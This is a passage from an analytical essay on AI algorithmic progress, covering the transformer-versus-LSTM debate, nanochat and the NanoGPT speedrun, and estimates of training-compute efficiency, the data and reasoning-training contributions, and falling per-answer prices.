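A commenter, apparently the independent writer Gwern Branwen, replied that the transformer was such an invention. He argued that hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters because LSTMs stopped improving at around that size. On speech data, where the fitted exponents were 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, he estimated that the transformer would have a 6.4-fold advantage after a 36,400-fold increase in compute. He thought this understated the transformer's advantage, since the speech models were already close to the lowest possible loss. He expected that, without transformers, a company would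 have spent perhaps $10 million on a large recurrent network, seen little improvement and given up. The longer the invention was delayed, the more unused compute would have been available when it arrived.

Christiano objected that nobody can observe what would have happened without the transformer. Researchers were already combining LSTMs with attention before it appeared, so they might have found something similar anyway. He also denied that a history like the transformer's would produce a sudden lead, which would require existing methods to stall far below the compute that developers already had. In his example, existing methods stall at 10²⁵ FLOP while researchers are working with 10³⁰, and a new method is more than ten times as efficient. If LSTMs stalled at all, they did so at about the scale that people were then using.

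The size of the gain in Christiano's example depends on the exponents. If the old and new methods tie at 10²⁵ FLOP, the exponents he made up for the example give a 3.6-fold gain at 10³⁰, while those that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the LSTM and the modern transformer give nearly 90-fold. But a field whose methods couldn't use that much compute might not have it available. Christiano allowed that AI researchers might be using only a small part of the world's compute, in which case a modest invention could set off a very rapid expansion in their use of it. He thought most of the feasible expansion would already have happened by the time AI became transformative.

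Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, expected progress to accelerate once AI systems helped to build better AI and better chips. He thought it unlikely that a secret algorithm with an enormous and unprecedented advantage would also arrive at just that time. He argued that when thousands of people contribute, there are usually enough advances for them to average out, and that this had been true of past advances in computer science. But he conceded that a field is more likely to pass a given milestone during an unusually large jump, such as AlexNet.

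Yudkowsky rejected this way of reasoning. He compared it to someone at the dawn of humanity surveying how high animals could fly to estimate whether a species would ever leave the atmosphere. People can fit the first aeroplane into a smooth trend in the history of transport afterwards, but he doubted that anyone at the time could have used such a trend to predict it.

These views differ on how LSTMs scale. If Branwen was right, the LSTM's curve should flatten at around 100 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 20.5 million, and up to that size the LSTM's loss kept falling, though more slowly than the transformer's. Their results can't confirm that LSTMs stall, but a 352-fold gain supports Branwen's broader claim that the gap becomes very large. His prediction that recurrent networks would have made no progress looks too strong. In 2023 Peng and colleagues trained RWKV, a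 recurrent network, with as many as 14 billion parameters. But they borrowed heavily from transformers, so RWKV doesn't clearly show how far recurrent networks would have progressed without them.

Christiano seems to have underestimated the size of the effect. He was looking for gains above tenfold, and the central estimate is far higher, at least when the baseline is an LSTM of a kind available in 2012. Part of that gain may come from the attention mechanisms that researchers had added to LSTMs before 2017. He was more accurate about timing. Between the original translation model and GPT-3, the compute used in a single training run grew about 95,000-fold. On the fitted curves, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grew about 40-fold as a result, but this happened over three years and a series of increasingly large models.

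Shulman's averaging argument fits this case less well, since a single design change accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. The rest of his view held up, since the transformer had clear predecessors and was not secret.

Yudkowsky gave no figure for transformers that later data could test. Cunningham and colleagues report that scores on a broad index of AI capabilities have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude, with no sign of a sudden break so far. Yudkowsky's answer to this kind of evidence, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that progress can be smooth on the right measure and still have abrupt effects on the things people care about.

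Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and within three years OpenAI had used it to train GPT-3. If Google had kept the design secret, it would have gained a modest advantage at first and a large one only after several years of expensive scaling. Rivals who already used attention would have had those years to find something similar.

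## Training a GPT-2 equivalent for far less money

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, a transformer with about 1.5 billion parameters, at an estimated cost of $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy matched its test scores for about $73 with nanochat, his open project for training small language models. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about six in this 600-fold drop in cost. The rest came from using the chips better, improving the model and its training, and choosing better training text, but it is much harder to tell how much each of these contributed.

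### The two training runs

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Karpathy's figures for both runs. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours, at a rental price of $8 an hour each:

32 × 168 × $8 = $43,008

nanochat trained for 3.04 hours on one machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which rents for about $24 an hour. The exact ratio of the two costs is 589, a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. Both figures cover only the final run and leave out the experiments that led up to it.

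The performance measure is the CORE score, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scored 0.2565 and nanochat 0.2585. The two models may still differ on other tasks. nanochat trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and GPT-2 trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. Educational text may be closer to the material the tests cover.

Karpathy turned the project into a contest to reach GPT-2's score fastest on the same hardware. The first four times listed below come from the project's page, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025).

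| Main change | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Speedup over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, January 2026 | 3.04 | $73 | |
| 8-bit arithmetic, larger model trained for less long | 2.91 | $70 | 1.04 |
| Larger batches | 2.76 | $66 | 1.05 |
| New dataset (Nvidia's ClimbMix) | 2.02 | $48 | 1.37 |
| About 20 changes found by AI agents | 1.80 | $43 | 1.12 |
| Latest reported record, March 2026 | 1.65 | $40 | 1.09 |

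The last two times are less certain because they come from The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) and the blog of Apidog, a software vendor. If they are right, the cost has now fallen nearly 1,100-fold in total.

The new dataset accounts for about half of the speedup since January on a logarithmic scale. Part of that is an artefact, because the last run on the old dataset exceeded GPT-2's score by more than the first run on the new one did.

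### What the records can establish

The cost of a training run depends on three things:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per dollar × share of the peak achieved)

Based on chip specifications and hourly prices, an H100 provides 6.3 times as many peak operations per dollar as a TPU v3 device. The TPU v3 device could do up to 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour, while an H100 can do about 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic for $3 an hour.

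In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach (2026), who led the study of LSTMs and transformers, estimates a larger hardware factor, about 11 between 2019 and 2024. He uses a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which is Nvidia's 16-bit figure for matrices in which half the entries are zero. Ordinary training doesn't use such matrices, so the factor should be about half as large.

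Dividing 589 by 6.3 leaves a factor of 94 for everything except hardware prices. To split it further, we need to know how many operations each run took. nanochat's first record took 4.33 × 10¹⁹, according to the project documentation on Mintlify. OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. Karpathy's figure of 100 billion tokens implies about ten passes and gives

6 × 1.5 billion × 100 billion = 9 × 10²⁰ operations

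This is 21 times nanochat's count. It also implies that OpenAI got only 11% of the peak speed out of its chips, while Karpathy got 50%, so better use of the hardware contributed a factor of 4.5:

6.3 × 4.5 × 21 ≈ 595

With twenty passes, about the average of Epoch AI's estimates, the last two factors become 2.3 and 42, but their product stays the same.

On either assumption, the number of operations needed fell only 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year. At the threefold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, it would have fallen about 2,000-fold in seven years.

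A 2024 result helps separate hardware gains from other improvements. Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 that year in 24 hours, also on eight H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. By January 2026, training on the same hardware took three hours. The comparison is rough because the 2024 model matched GPT-2 on a different test, but new chips can't account for any of the eightfold speedup.

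### Byrnes's account

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the learning algorithm itself has improved much less than people think. He puts the gain since 2018 at probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and the correct settings for it, which include the Chinchilla rule. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for the smaller refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps 2 for newer ones they did not test, which multiply to about 9. His estimate was three- to fivefold in an earlier version of the post, and he raised it after readers pointed out methods he had missed.

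Byrnes attributes the rest of what people call algorithmic progress to other causes. Engineers have made it affordable to train on long passages, which he considers important but can't quantify. They have also written faster code and used less precise arithmetic. Such optimisations might speed up a careless first version 20-fold, but the gains are limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip or store a number in less than one bit. Training text has also improved. Some innovations, such as training models to reason at length, mainly give models new abilities, and he doesn't think an efficiency factor describes these innovations well.

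This leads Byrnes to doubt Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold progress a year, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. He suspects the guess counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them is hard enough that utilisation falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who has already counted the extra chips at 60% utilisation should not add that gain again. One reader objected that Amodei was describing only the current rate. Byrnes accepts that progress may have been somewhat slower before, but not by enough to make the seven-year total believable.

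He uses nanochat as a check on his account and suggests a possible split:

6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600

| Cause | Byrnes's factor | Factor from the run records | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 6.3 | Prices and chip specifications |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 | 2.3 to 4.5 | Inferred from GPT-2's unknown number of passes |
| Model and optimiser | 5 | 21 to 42, together with data | Byrnes's guess |
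| Better data | 8 | (included above) | Byrnes's guess |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Byrnes chose the factors so that they multiply to 600. He says he did not check the split in detail and has never trained a language model himself. The records also don't show how much of the saving came from the model and how much from the data. Gundlach estimates that better text, with the amount of text held fixed, accounted for only a 2- to 4-fold saving. He thinks OpenAI could have saved a good deal more by using a larger dataset of the same quality, so that GPT-2 wasn't trained on the same pages many times.

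### Objections from the discussion

Before Byrnes raised his estimate to tenfold, one reader listed more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and claimed that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gave about a twofold gain by itself. Gundlach replied that his study deliberately stopped in 2023. Byrnes now allows a factor of 2 for newer methods, but this is a guess, so the gap in the evidence remains. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from older methods didn't multiply in full when combined, and the same is probably true of the untested ones.

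The same reader compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two openly documented families from 2023 to reach the same score. No published algorithm explained the difference. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Neither of them could show whether the cause was data or an unpublished technique, but competitors could not copy either one from a paper.

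Some readers would also object that the gains from better data are algorithmic, because software selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu and better algorithms produce better machine-written text. On that definition, Byrnes's own figures imply a 40-fold gain from algorithms instead of a fivefold one.

Utilisation is also disputed. Published figures for large training runs rose from 30% in 2019 to between 38% and 55% in recent years, a gain of less than twofold. Byrnes now says he would expect so small a gain, since engineers have to work hard to keep utilisation level as clusters grow. If OpenAI had reached 40% utilisation with GPT-2, the run would have taken 75 times as many operations as nanochat's, and nearly all of the 94-fold gain would have come from the model and the data. But the run would also have made about 36 passes through the text, well above the usual estimates.

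### The contest to train a small model fastest

Many of nanochat's improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024. Entrants in its main track race to train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. They all use eight H100s and train on the same dataset, FineWeb, so none of the gains come from better data.

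The first record was 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, according to an April analysis by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In June, a post relayed by Backlist (2026) claimed a time of 77.3 seconds (about 1.29 minutes), which would be a 35-fold speedup.

METR sorted the records by the origin of the idea, with help from an AI model:

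| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 | 14% |

Some of the largest gains took little ingenuity. One entrant got a 30% speedup by switching to a newly released library for computing attention. The most influential invention was an optimiser called Muon. An ordinary optimiser's update to a table of weights tends to be large in a few directions and tiny in the rest. Muon evens out the sizes with a few matrix multiplications, so the network also learns from the weaker directions. Later gains have been smaller. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists a faster routine for one type of matrix multiplication, which saved a second.

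Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations, and only a factor of 1.1 from running them faster. That factor looks too low, because Byrnes reports that one software upgrade alone gave a 9% speedup. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the operation counts, and he notes that the starting code was already well optimised.

The contest's rate of progress depends on the starting date. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is more than sixfold a year. Gundlach instead spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, because the contest started from a GPT-2-style model, and gets 1.6-fold a year. His figure is the better guide to how fast researchers find new methods, because the faster rate largely reflects how quickly people can apply existing ones. METR found that the first 20 records mostly used published techniques.

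New gains have become fairly expensive. In July, METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $2,500. At that rate, halving the training time again would cost about $170,000 in labour. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

AI agents have started to contribute. In an earlier test, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, AI models struggled to reproduce known records even with detailed hints. METR has since had agents try to improve on record 78. The best recent models made real gains, equivalent to up to about $3,000 of human work, while the apparent gains from older models were only noise. On a separate track where entrants may change little besides the optimiser, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents reduced the number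 of training steps to 2,930, 2% below the human record of 2,990. The agents used about 14,000 chip-hours to find this improvement.

### Small models and public methods

A contest that lasts 77 seconds rewards methods that help a small model immediately, so a method that helps only in large runs would lose. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, also expects some of its tricks not to work on larger models, according to Gundlach. But most seem to work at least partly at larger scale, since the gains at 1.5 billion parameters were only slightly smaller than at 124 million.

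nanochat tries to exclude tricks of this kind by accepting only changes that work at every model size it supports. Even so, settings that suit one size can be wrong for another. Its original batch size had been tuned on a 12-layer model, and doubling it made the 26-layer model train 5% faster. The largest training runs now probably use more than 20 million times as much compute as nanochat, and neither contest can show which of its gains would survive at that scale.

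Every method in these contests is public. nanochat's licence lets anyone reuse the code, including commercially, and the speedrun publishes the code behind each record. The developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have already adopted Muon. A newcomer can therefore get the full 600-fold saving by renting one machine for an afternoon. Established companies can do the same, and they can also apply the methods that work at larger scale to far larger training runs.

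## The training compute needed to match earlier models since 2023

Researchers infer changes in efficiency since 2023 from published test scores and estimates of training compute, and seldom retrain the large models themselves. Two studies from December 2025 reached quite different estimates, but they largely measured different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, put the fall at 16- to 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Both estimates are well above the threefold annual rate usually quoted for 2012 to 2023.

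### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can only compare models of roughly similar ability. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would both score nearly perfectly on WinoGrande, an easy test of what a pronoun refers to.

The *Rosetta Stone* team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many models took several of the same tests, which links the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. The team assumed that

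score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the S-shaped curve that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. On an invented benchmark with D = 2.0 and α = 3, GPT-4 (C = 1.60) would score 23% and GPT-5 (C = 2.65) would score 88%.

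A program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit does not use release dates or training compute. On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

One number can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, are better at coding than their overall capability estimates predict and worse at guessing where a photograph was taken. Developers may also tune models for well-known tests. To check for this, the team compared benchmarks on which leading developers report results with those on which they don't. Capability estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

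### Converting capability into compute

The team then related capability to training compute F with a straight line:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with training compute F, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. Only three model families had enough data, all from Meta, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units of capability. Each model's b is then its capability minus k ln F. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year.

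Suppose a model needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some capability. A year later b is 0.297 higher, so k ln F can be 0.297 lower for the same result:

F(old) / F(new) = e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 5.9

About 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is then enough. The answer depends heavily on which family supplies the slope:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
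| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The team's overall range of 1- to 50-fold covers all three intervals. A low slope means that adding compute improves capability only a little, which raises the estimate for two reasons. Better methods and data must explain more of the observed improvement, and matching each unit of that improvement through compute alone would take more compute. The team could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 had such a low slope and trusted that result less, but had no strong reason to drop it.

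Estimating the line's slope instead from all models with known compute gives a gain of 2.7-fold a year. This is probably too low, because newer models had better methods as well as more compute, and the slope includes the effect of both. A regression on both compute and release date gives 20-fold a year, but the two are so closely correlated that their effects can't be reliably separated.

### Records for the least compute

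Scher estimated the fall in training compute without using the slope. He used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten benchmarks. At scores five points apart, he listed the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through these records. At a score of 20, eight models set records between March 2023 and July 2025, and the compute they used fell 8.6-fold a year.

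The median across all the scores is a 16-fold fall a year. The 60-fold figure (57-fold before rounding) is a weighted average on a logarithmic scale, with weights that Scher chose by judgement. Without the score of 45, where six records in seven months imply a 30,000-fold yearly fall, the same weights give about 25-fold.

Such extreme rates can appear when the first model to reach a score is unusually inefficient. The first model to reach 45 was xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did about as well with apparently far less compute, but no developer had become ten times more efficient in that week. *Rosetta Stone* describes the same problem with GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as one month of progress would imply a 244 million-fold gain over a year.

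Errors in the compute estimates also push the result up, because a model whose compute is underestimated appears to set a new record for efficiency. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a 200-fold figure before he corrected the compute estimates for a couple of models.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on *A Rosetta Stone*, argued that Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model were driving Scher's result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he still preferred the median. He also thought the method overstates progress, because developers have increasingly trained models for the benchmarks and some test questions may have leaked into the training text. But he agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress.

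Scher and Shah made similar forecasts. Scher expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient Chinese model from September 2025, to fall 20-fold within a year, and Shah expected it to fall about 13-fold. Scher's 80% range for catch-up progress was 2- to 200-fold.

### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the main results and, for each rate, the implied time until matching an existing model takes 100 times less compute.

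| Method | Yearly reduction | Time for a 100-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 38 benchmarks, slope from all models | 2.7-fold | 56 months |
| 38 benchmarks, slope from LLaMA families (main estimate) | 6-fold | 31 months |
| Same slope, following the models with the best methods and data | 9-fold | 25 months |
| 38 benchmarks, least-compute records, median | 10-fold | 24 months |
| Ten-benchmark index, least-compute records, median | 16-fold | 20 months |
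| Ten-benchmark index, least-compute records, weighted average | 57-fold | 14 months |

The two studies' estimates are closer, at 10 and 16 instead of 6 and 16, when both are based on least-compute records. *Rosetta Stone* considers that method less reliable because its results ranged from 2- to 400-fold. Scher responds that the method uses more models than *Rosetta Stone*'s main estimate, whose slope depends on only 12.

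The remaining difference is mostly one of definition. The sixfold estimate follows the most capable models of each period, while the records belong to whichever model needs the least compute to match an earlier result. A developer matching an earlier result knows it is possible, may know how it was achieved, and can distil from a stronger model, which a developer at the frontier can't do. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which had to exist first.

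*Rosetta Stone* therefore excluded distilled models, while Scher included them because followers do use them. Each choice suits the question being asked. The exclusion barely changed the *Rosetta Stone* estimate, which was fivefold with distilled models included. That may only be because the paper couldn't identify them, since developers often don't disclose distillation.

The choice of tests matters too. Scher's index includes many recent benchmarks that require tool use. Hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023, so older models look weak and newer ones seem to catch up with them faster.

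The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. Before the later stages of training, the two performed about equally. The newer model did much better after training to reason at length, but it also produces far more tokens per answer.

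The faster rates are the relevant ones for governments that want to restrict dangerous models by limiting training compute. *The Closing Window* points out that governments would have to keep lowering the limit as efficiency improves, until small clusters that nobody monitors could train such models.

### How much comes from better data

All these estimates count gains from better training data as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI suspects that data account for most of the gain, drawing on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025). Millidge compares Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, which he says has a practically identical design and training procedure. Qwen3 scores far higher on benchmarks, partly because its training set was larger. That set also contained huge amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and exam-style questions, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages.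 He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers.

He also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data written or checked by people. Each took in around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell. He concedes that none of this is detailed evidence, and proposes testing the question directly by training old and new designs on old and new text with the same compute.

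*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an analysis on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports such an experiment. It used one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a fully documented open model. Each model was tested on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Over the six years, better text improved results as much as multiplying compute by 12, and better recipes as much as multiplying it by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two thirds of the combined gain.

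Combining the newest text with the newest recipe gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold. The two gains therefore clearly overlap in terms of compute. The analysis describes them as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap when they combined changes to the network.

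The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more in small models, but weaker evidence about large ones. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages many times. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) reviews earlier work that also found the value of filtering depends on the compute budget. Recipes may become more important at scale, since many of the changes since 2019 were meant to stop large training runs from failing. The tests also affect the result. The Pile, a collection rich in research papers and code, did worse than the 2019 web text, probably because the tests are in ordinary English prose.

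Most of the text collections were also selected from the same public web crawl. The experiment did not include the machine-written and expert-written material that Millidge considers very important, so it may understate the effect of data in commercial models.

### What reasoning training adds

The estimates for 2012 to 2023 were based on how well models predict text. This is a poor measure of the gains from reasoning training, one of the largest improvements since then, because the model cannot work anything out before it predicts the next token. In reasoning training, the developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, has it write out long chains of intermediate steps, and makes the steps that led to correct answers more probable. This makes the model better at solving mathematics problems, but may not make it better at predicting a Wikipedia article.

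Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, converted this gain into training compute. It fitted a curve to the pretraining compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute a GPT model would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to GPT-4o's compute.

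Across several models and three tests of science and mathematics, the central estimate of the gain was about tenfold, and estimates for the Claude models ranged from 1- to 100-fold. Only part of this gain came from more efficient training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, and comparing the two modes suggests that better training and longer answers contributed about equally, roughly threefold each. The longer answers used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which users pay for each time.

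The gain also varies a lot between tasks. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and creative writing barely benefited. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in thousands of open-weight models. It estimated the score that the best models reach, after all later training, for a given amount of pretraining compute. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to that score on a test of broad knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and following instructions.

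Over time, the attainable score kept rising in mathematics but hardly moved on four of the six tests. These results may still be compatible with sixfold yearly progress, because Zhang and colleagues compared each period with the next, and the later periods lasted only three months. At sixfold a year, efficiency improves just 1.6-fold in three months, which their method could easily miss.

Most estimates leave out the compute used for reasoning training. Scher counts only pretraining compute but uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort. He believes that later training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models he studied, though not for Grok 4. That share may be growing. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training for GPT-5, on top of a smaller model. If post-training rises from a tenth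 of a developer's training compute to half of it in one year, counting only pretraining will overstate that year's efficiency gain by a factor of 1.8, so a true gain of 3.3-fold will look like sixfold.

### The present split between compute and algorithms

The *Rosetta Stone* figures give a rough split between compute and other sources of progress. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, of which better methods and data account for 0.297, or 54%. The other 0.253 units correspond to compute growth of e^(0.253/0.168), or 4.5-fold a year, which agrees with separate estimates of four- to fivefold.

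This share is less sensitive to the slope than the efficiency factor is. LLaMA 2's slope gives a share of 47% and a factor of 4, while LLaMA 3.1's gives a share of 73% and a factor of 20. But across the team's full range for the yearly rise in b, from 0.1 to 0.5 units, the share could be anywhere from 18% to 91%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives fivefold yearly growth in compute and 2- to 6-fold growth in efficiency, which implies an algorithmic share of 30% to 53% on a logarithmic scale.

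A reasonable central guess is therefore that algorithms and compute contributed equally, provided that "algorithms" includes data. If two thirds of the algorithmic half came from data, as in the small-scale experiment, network designs and training procedures would account for only about a sixth of the total. At the catch-up rate of 57-fold a year, the algorithmic share would be 72%, but that rate applies to developers catching up with the leaders, not to the leaders themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute of top models had risen nearly 5,000-fold and attributed most of the frontier's improvement to that increase, even though the smallest model able to reach one modest score needed only a fiftieth as much compute as before.

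Algorithmic progress might not continue if compute stopped growing, because some methods only help in larger training runs. However, Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. For example, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, probably with less training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation for the improvement.

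The developers of the leading closed models have not disclosed the training compute, F, for their 2026 models. Outsiders can still rank these models by capability. In September 2026, Epoch AI's index, a rescaled version of the *Rosetta Stone* scale, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. But without F, outsiders can't calculate b for either model, so they can't tell whether OpenAI's lead came from better methods or a larger training run. They also can't check whether a slope measured on Meta's older models still holds.

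Missing compute figures already affect the estimates for earlier years. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, plausibly with less compute, but Scher left it out because he had no good estimate of its compute. Including it would have made his steepest trend less steep. This uncertainty also affects forecasts. Tadepalli simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, and found that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs.

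## The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Developers of the leading closed models keep their training compute secret but publish their prices. When customers pay less each year for answers of the same quality, a likely reason is that the answers take less compute to produce. Prices are therefore a second measure of efficiency, though an indirect one, because they also depend on chip costs and the seller's profit.

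Falling prices for a fixed level of performance measure the efficiency of running a model, which can improve even when training takes more compute. A standard model with N parameters uses about 2 × N operations to process each token, and training it on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D. Suppose a developer halves a model's size and keeps its quality the same by training it on three times as much text. Training then takes 1.5 times as much compute, but producing each token takes half as much.

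### The cost of one answer

Developers usually charge by the token, with one price for text the customer sends and another for text the model writes. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per question, because models that reason at length write far more tokens. A hypothetical model priced at $10 per million tokens that answers in 1,000 tokens costs one cent per question. Another priced at $2 per million that reasons for 20,000 tokens costs four cents.

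Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI took this into account in their September 2026 study, *The plunging price of thought*. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, they counted the tokens each model used as well as the price of each token. For each benchmark score, they then found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. They used five benchmarks with data going back to 2023: GPQA Diamond, two sets of mathematics problems (a mock version of the AIME contest and the first three levels of FrontierMath), chess puzzles, and puzzles based on an unfamiliar game.

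The cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% (0.53⁴) of the original cost remains after a year, a 13-fold fall.

The study's best-known example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for guessing. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right, and a model must answer 81.25% correctly (25 + 0.75 × 75) to score 75%. OpenAI's o3 reached this level at about $0.30 a question. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's summer 2026 range, reached it at $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall according to Pplware.

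That is far faster than the average. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* dates o3's result to spring 2025, about 15 months before Luna. At a 13-fold yearly fall, the cost would have dropped only about 25-fold in that time, or about 47-fold if o3's result dates to January 2025, as some press accounts say. OpenAI also cut Luna's price by 80% three weeks after launch. If the study used the new price, that cut accounts for a factor of five, or about a quarter of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

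Costs fell by 39% to 43% a quarter (roughly 7- to 10-fold a year) for the two sets of puzzles and by 50% to 52% a quarter (roughly 16- to 19-fold a year) for mathematics. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that FrontierMath costs barely moved between 2025 and 2026 and then fell sharply in mid-2026, so a trend fitted a few months earlier would have looked quite different.

Prices fell fastest when a level of performance was new. Averaged over the five benchmarks, they fell 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) just after a model first reached a level and 32% a quarter (just under fivefold a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first developer to reach a level can charge extra until competitors arrive, but they did not test this. The first model to reach a level may also often be inefficient, as Grok 3 was in training. Either explanation would produce a steep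 early fall without unusually fast progress in algorithms.

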